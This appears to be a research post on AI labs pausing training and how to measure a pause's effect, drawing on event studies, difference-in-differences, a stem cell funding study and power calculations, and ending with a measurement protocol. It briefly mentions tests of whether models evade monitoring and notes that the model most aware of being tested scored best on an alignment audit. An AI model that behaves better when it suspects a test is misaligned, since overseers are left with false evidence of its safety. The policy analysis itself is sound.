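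Irving accuses Alexander of attacking the weakest version of a unilateral pause, and says that Alexander admits as much well into his post. In Irving's version, the lab restarts if others don't stop. This depends on there being a reasonable chance that other labs will stop too, or on a failed attempt being one that would set the lab back little.

Lifland's estimates suggest that a lab would lose very little by trying a narrow slowdown. Delaying one pre-training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. If a failed trial scored 1.9 in the original game instead of 1.5, a 9% chance that a rival would match it would be enough to justify trying. But such a small delay does little good by itself, and a rival might not think it worth matching.

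Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones could have a larger effect. Lifland estimates that if the wait were kept up throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these figures are uncertain. Lifland also sees the 14-day wait as useful practice. Practice matters for Alexander's plan too, because without it careful labs would first try to pause together when each had the most to gain by cheating.

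Irving doesn't think a conditional pause is always easier to arrange than a plain one. Both require a company to decide that the danger is serious, but a conditional pause also requires it to judge whether its rivals have really followed, often from ambiguous evidence. He doubts that companies tend to act on such evidence.

Events in the summer of 2026 show how hard that judgement could be. Suppose OpenAI had promised on 18 August to stay paused only if Anthropic joined within two weeks. The deadline would have fallen at about the time Anthropic disclosed that it had already paused some of its training, so OpenAI might have restarted without knowing about that pause. Even after the disclosure, OpenAI would have had to decide whether a pause that Anthropic made for its own reasons, and that covered only some unreleased models, counted as a match. A lab that makes such an offer needs to define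 a match in advance and find someone both sides trust to confirm it, such as the outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic.

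## How could the effect of a pause be measured?

Evaluators inside a lab can confirm that a training run has stopped. Measuring the effect of the pause is harder, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. An analyst has to estimate that from the lab's plans, its past record or the behaviour of other labs.

### A measure for each outcome

| Outcome | Measure | Strength | Main fault |
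|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to the company | Planned dates against actual dates | Closest to what the pause changed | Plans are private and often slip anyway |
| Delay to the frontier | Capability indices and release dates | Public, and cover several labs | Coarse, and leave out unreleased models |
| Transfer to rivals | Usage, revenue and hiring | Companies have frequent, detailed records | Prices, new products and chip shortages move them too |
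| New safety methods | Documented adoption by another lab | Outsiders can date and check it | Labs seldom describe their security or credit a rival |
| Changed behaviour by others | Dated policy changes and matching pauses | Dates can rule out some causes | Many possible causes at the same time |

Capability indices are too coarse to detect the effect of a short pause. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured from September 2024, 11 days of progress amounts to about 0.4 points. The 90% confidence interval for OpenAI's model o3 is 3.2 points wide, or nearly three months of progress at that rate. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Epoch AI gives a range almost seven points wide, or about six months. A six-week delay to the whole frontier would amount to 1.6 points and could easily go unnoticed.

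Release dates are exact to the day, but they can follow the underlying work by months. According to 机器之心, Anthropic had an internal model in August 2026 that it still had not released in early December. A pause might therefore not affect what customers can buy until several months later.

Usage and revenue respond faster, but a chip shortage can distort them. Because OpenAI limited new subscriptions in September, a drop in sign-ups that month would be weak evidence of what customers thought of the pause. Spending by existing customers is a better measure, especially if an analyst can see what the same customers spend with rivals. People can take months to change jobs, so hiring data is slower, and few publish their reasons for moving.

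A recent exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic shows what good evidence of adoption looks like, although neither company's pause caused it. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him admitting that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's losses and wrote that he was "responding in kind". The evidence is good because Anthropic named its source and published 12 days after OpenAI, and because labs had rarely shared such data before.

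Dates are most useful for ruling out a pause as the cause of a policy change. A bill that a legislator drafted in June can't be a response to a pause in August. A bill from September might be, but only drafts, meeting records or the legislator's own account could show whether it was a response to the pause or to the incident that led to the pause.

### What a lab can measure internally

Pretraining loss is an early indicator of progress because a lab can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The loss of Anthropic's internal models fell from 0.238 in August to 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November. At that pace, it would fall by between 0.001 and 0.003 in 11 days. Outsiders who see only three decimal places could hardly detect that change, though a lab with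 a large enough test set might.

But loss doesn't measure most of what happens after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan describing it as "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's version of the capability index (137 against 149). Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. A pause in reinforcement learning, like OpenAI's in the summer, could therefore set back a lab's capabilities without changing its loss.

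Labs also measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of two loss curves but not their heights. Even the shapes may be unreliable. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI used little test data, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the recent steep fall in OpenAI's loss could be a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

A lab could also manipulate the number. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite, because it treats any text containing a Z as impossible, but it could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch such a crude trick, and they worry more about subtle ones. Kaplan similarly worries that a worse loss costs a company almost nothing, since customers don't pay for loss.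 To lower its general capability score, by contrast, a company would have to weaken its product or lie. A lab that wanted its pause to look like a large sacrifice would face the same temptation to manipulate its loss.

Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding a capability score after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the labs would check the results. Anthropic had already proposed publishing how a lab divides its computing power, which is probably the most useful of these measures for studying a pause. Those figures could show whether chips moved from capabilities to safety, stood idle or went to customers. Outside estimates are a poor substitute, since people often overestimate the computing power behind Anthropic's models, according to Sam McCandlish, a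 co-founder of the company, who says most of them used fewer than 10^26 operations each in 2026.

Judging Anthropic's November delay also requires a measure of alignment, since improving alignment was a main purpose of the delay. Kaplan's post gives scores for misaligned behaviour in an automated audit of four recent models, where lower is better. The scores fall from 3.19 for the smallest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2, and Kaplan thinks stronger pretraining may be part of the reason. If so, the next model would probably score better even without the delay, and Anthropic would need a larger improvement than pretraining predicts to show that the delay helped. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it might be in a test, which may have improved its score.

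### Ways to estimate the counterfactual

An event study compares what happened after a known date with what earlier data predicted, so for an AI pause it would compare the lab with its own recent past. OpenAI's September pause needs two dates. Work stopped on 20 September, so research output could change from then. The public did not know until 25 September, so customers and investors could react only from that date, unless the news leaked. The method needs data from just one company, but it cannot separate the effect of the pause from the effects of other events at the time. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra three days after the announcement, and the White House accord followed a day later, so even a one-week study would mix the effects of several events.

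Over longer periods, the result depends on how the analyst extends the old trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four capability measures and compared how well they predicted data not used in the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. If progress is accelerating but the analyst extends a straight line, a lab delayed by a pause may still appear to be on schedule.

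Difference-in-differences adds a comparison group. Suppose spending by OpenAI's existing customers grew by 5% in the month before OpenAI paused and 2% in the month of the pause, while spending by Google's existing customers grew by 5% and then 4%. OpenAI's growth fell by three percentage points and Google's by one, so the estimated effect of the pause is a loss of two percentage points. This assumes that growth at both companies would have changed equally without the pause. If some of OpenAI's customers moved to Google, they raised Google's growth, and the estimate exaggerates OpenAI's loss.

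A synthetic control replaces the single comparison company with a weighted mixture of companies. An analyst might find that 50% Google, 30% Anthropic and 20% Meta closely matched OpenAI's capability scores before the pause, then use the same mixture to predict what OpenAI would have scored without it. This works badly for a lab that leads the field, because no average of weaker labs can equal it. Analysts usually test whether the gap between actual and predicted scores could be due to chance by repeating the exercise for every lab that did not pause and checking whether the pausing lab's gap is the largest. With four comparison labs, it would be the largest one time in five by chance. Reaching the usual 5% standard would take 19 comparison labs, far more than there are at the frontier.

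### A model study from stem cell research

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) used difference-in-differences to measure how a US funding policy affected research. In August 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body, but only for cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still study newer lines with private or state money, but those who also had federal grants needed a separate laboratory to do so. Because the government imposed the restriction, the study provides evidence on how to measure a slowdown and how researchers recover from one, but not on why anyone would choose to slow down.

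Furman and colleagues took 16 important early papers on these cells and counted how many later papers cited them each year, treating citations as a sign that research was building on the original work. They compared papers by US authors with papers by authors elsewhere, then made the same comparison for RNA interference, a method of switching genes off. Both fields grew out of American breakthroughs in 1998 and had spread abroad at similar rates, but the policy affected only stem cells. If the US share of stem cell research fell without a similar fall in RNA interference, the cause was probably the policy or the uncertainty around it.

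| Period | US stem cell output compared with the expected level |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |
| 2007 alone | No statistically clear difference |

Over the whole period, US output was 35–40% below the expected level, though output with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001. A study that ended in 2003 would have found a severe loss and no recovery. The 25 leading US universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while other American institutions had not fully caught up by 2007. Money seems to explain part of this difference. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. For AI, this suggests that the rebound after a pause could be larger at a rich lab and could take much longer to appear than the pause lasted.

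The result depended heavily on the choice of comparison field. Scientists who could not get money for work on human embryonic stem cells could switch to animal and adult stem cells. The policy could therefore raise output in that research, so it could not show what would have happened without the policy. With this comparison, the US decline was clear only in 2002 and 2003. An AI lab's other projects have the same flaw as a comparison, since staff often move to them during a pause.

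The estimates compare the United States with other countries, so they overstate the fall in US output if foreign scientists did more because Americans were doing less. Furman and colleagues also could not separate the effect of the policy from that of the uncertainty after the 2000 election, which may account for some of the drop in 2001.

### Why these methods strain in AI

The stem cell study had data from hundreds of laboratories, whose researchers published their results, and the studies of drug failures and device recalls drew on thousands of projects and submissions. Frontier AI has only a few leading labs, and their best models are often unreleased. An AI study might have to treat one company's release of one model as a single data point.

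The comparison labs may also respond to the same incident. After the Hugging Face break-in, a lab that did not pause any work might still have moved engineers to security. If that slowed its research, comparing it with OpenAI would understate how much the pause delayed OpenAI.

Most AI pauses so far began because something had gone wrong. Even without a pause, the July break-in would have taken up engineers' time and might have worried customers, so a before-and-after comparison measures the incident and the pause together. The ideal comparison would be with a lab that had a similar incident and kept training. Furman and colleagues explain that the change under study must also surprise the people it affects, since otherwise they may adjust beforehand. Anthropic's November delay wasn't prompted by an incident, but Anthropic chose the date and knew how its research was going.

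A lab could avoid some of these problems by running an experiment. If it has paused 60 small jobs that are equally safe to resume, it could pick 30 at random to restart immediately and restart the other 30 two weeks later. Comparing the two groups would show how much of the two-week delay remained after three months. The groups would be alike on average, and the incident would have affected both. But the experiment couldn't measure the effect on rivals, and small jobs may recover more easily than a frontier training run.

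### How long would a delay have to be?

A power calculation estimates how large an effect must be before a study is likely to detect it. Assume that the gaps between a lab's major releases have a standard deviation of 21 days, so that a typical gap is about three weeks longer or shorter than average, and that eight earlier gaps set the baseline. For one later release, the smallest delay the study could reliably detect is:

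2.8 × 21 × √(1 + 1/8) ≈ 62 days

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real delay of that length. The square root accounts for chance variation in the timing of the new release and for the error in an average based on only eight gaps.

An 11-day pause is far below the threshold. Even if it delayed the release by the full 11 days, the study would have about an 8% chance of detecting the delay, barely above the 5% rate of false alarms. The chance is 47% for a six-week delay. If the release came exactly when the baseline predicted, the data would still be consistent with a delay of up to about six weeks, so failing to detect a delay would not be evidence that there was none.

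Even an unlimited number of earlier gaps would lower the threshold only from 62 days to 59, because the timing of the new release would still vary by chance. The threshold rises to about 73 days after accounting for the uncertainty in the standard deviation, which is estimated from only eight gaps. Combining pauses would help more, but to detect an average delay of 11 days, the study would need 32 separate 11-day pauses, each with its own baseline.

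There are too few real release dates to replace the assumed figures. Epoch AI dates OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini, o1 and o3 to 12 September 2024, 17 December 2024 and 16 April 2025. The gaps between them are 96 and 120 days, with a standard deviation of 17 days. That is close to the assumed 21 days, but two gaps could easily give a misleading figure. Release schedules also change. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came out within three months of each other in 2026, so older gaps may be a poor guide to when the next model is due.

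A lab's own forecasts could be much more precise than its release history. If the errors in eight earlier forecasts had a standard deviation of five days, the same formula would give a threshold of about 15 days. Detecting an 11-day delay would require a standard deviation below four days. A lab might be able to forecast the end of a training run that precisely, because the run's length depends largely on computing speed, but probably not a product launch.

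### A protocol for the next pause

Most of the preparation has to happen before anyone knows that there will be a pause, because incidents come without warning.

**Before a pause:**

- Every month, the lab forecasts when its next models will finish pretraining, finish reinforcement learning and go on sale, and what loss and capability scores they will reach.
- It gives the forecasts to outside evaluators, who keep a record of how far earlier ones missed. A lab that wants its pauses to look costly has a reason to forecast dates that are too early, and this record would expose the habit.
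- It records normal rates of customer losses, staff departures and job offers refused, and which safety projects are already under way.
- If it may offer a conditional pause, it defines what would count as a match by a rival.

**During the pause:**

- The lab logs when each job stops and restarts, and why. The evaluators estimate how many of those days security repairs would have required anyway.
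- It records how many chips stand idle, serve customers or move to other research, and which staff change jobs.
- It dates the start of each new safety project and notes whether the work could have gone ahead during training.
- It keeps a list of other events that could affect the results, such as price changes, limits on new customers and rivals' releases.

**After the pause:**

- The lab compares the actual dates and scores with the last forecast from before the pause. It does this when training restarts, then after three, six and twelve months. A single early measurement could overstate the lasting delay, because Larsen and colleagues expect a lab to catch up quickly once it can use the methods it has saved up.
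- Evaluators test each new safety method on failures its designers have not seen.
- Customers and staff who left answer a short survey about their reasons, run by someone outside the company.

The lab should immediately publish the start date, scope and restart condition, since none of these has to reveal how its models work. After six months it should publish the estimated delay with a margin of error, the changes in computing use, and the evaluators' view of whether the restart condition was met. It could keep exact losses and methods private if publishing them would help competitors. METR's assessment of Anthropic is a workable example. Anthropic could redact confidential material, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

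Everyone involved should also agree beforehand on which results would count:

- **Transfer:** Existing customers or staff leave at a rate above the normal range, a rival gains them, and they give the pause as a reason. If most are still with the rival after six months, the transfer is lasting. Faster growth at a rival is not enough.
- **Adoption:** Another lab starts using a method after the pausing lab publishes it, and either credits that lab or copies a distinctive detail. The pause deserves credit only if the log shows that the method depended on it. An outside evaluator should confirm that the method is in use, since a lab can announce a safeguard without applying it widely.
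- **Signalling:** A rival or government takes a costly step that its earlier plans did not include, and its records or officials link the step to the pause and not just to the incident. A rival's pause counts if it meets the definition of a match. Praise, open letters and general support for slowing down don't count.
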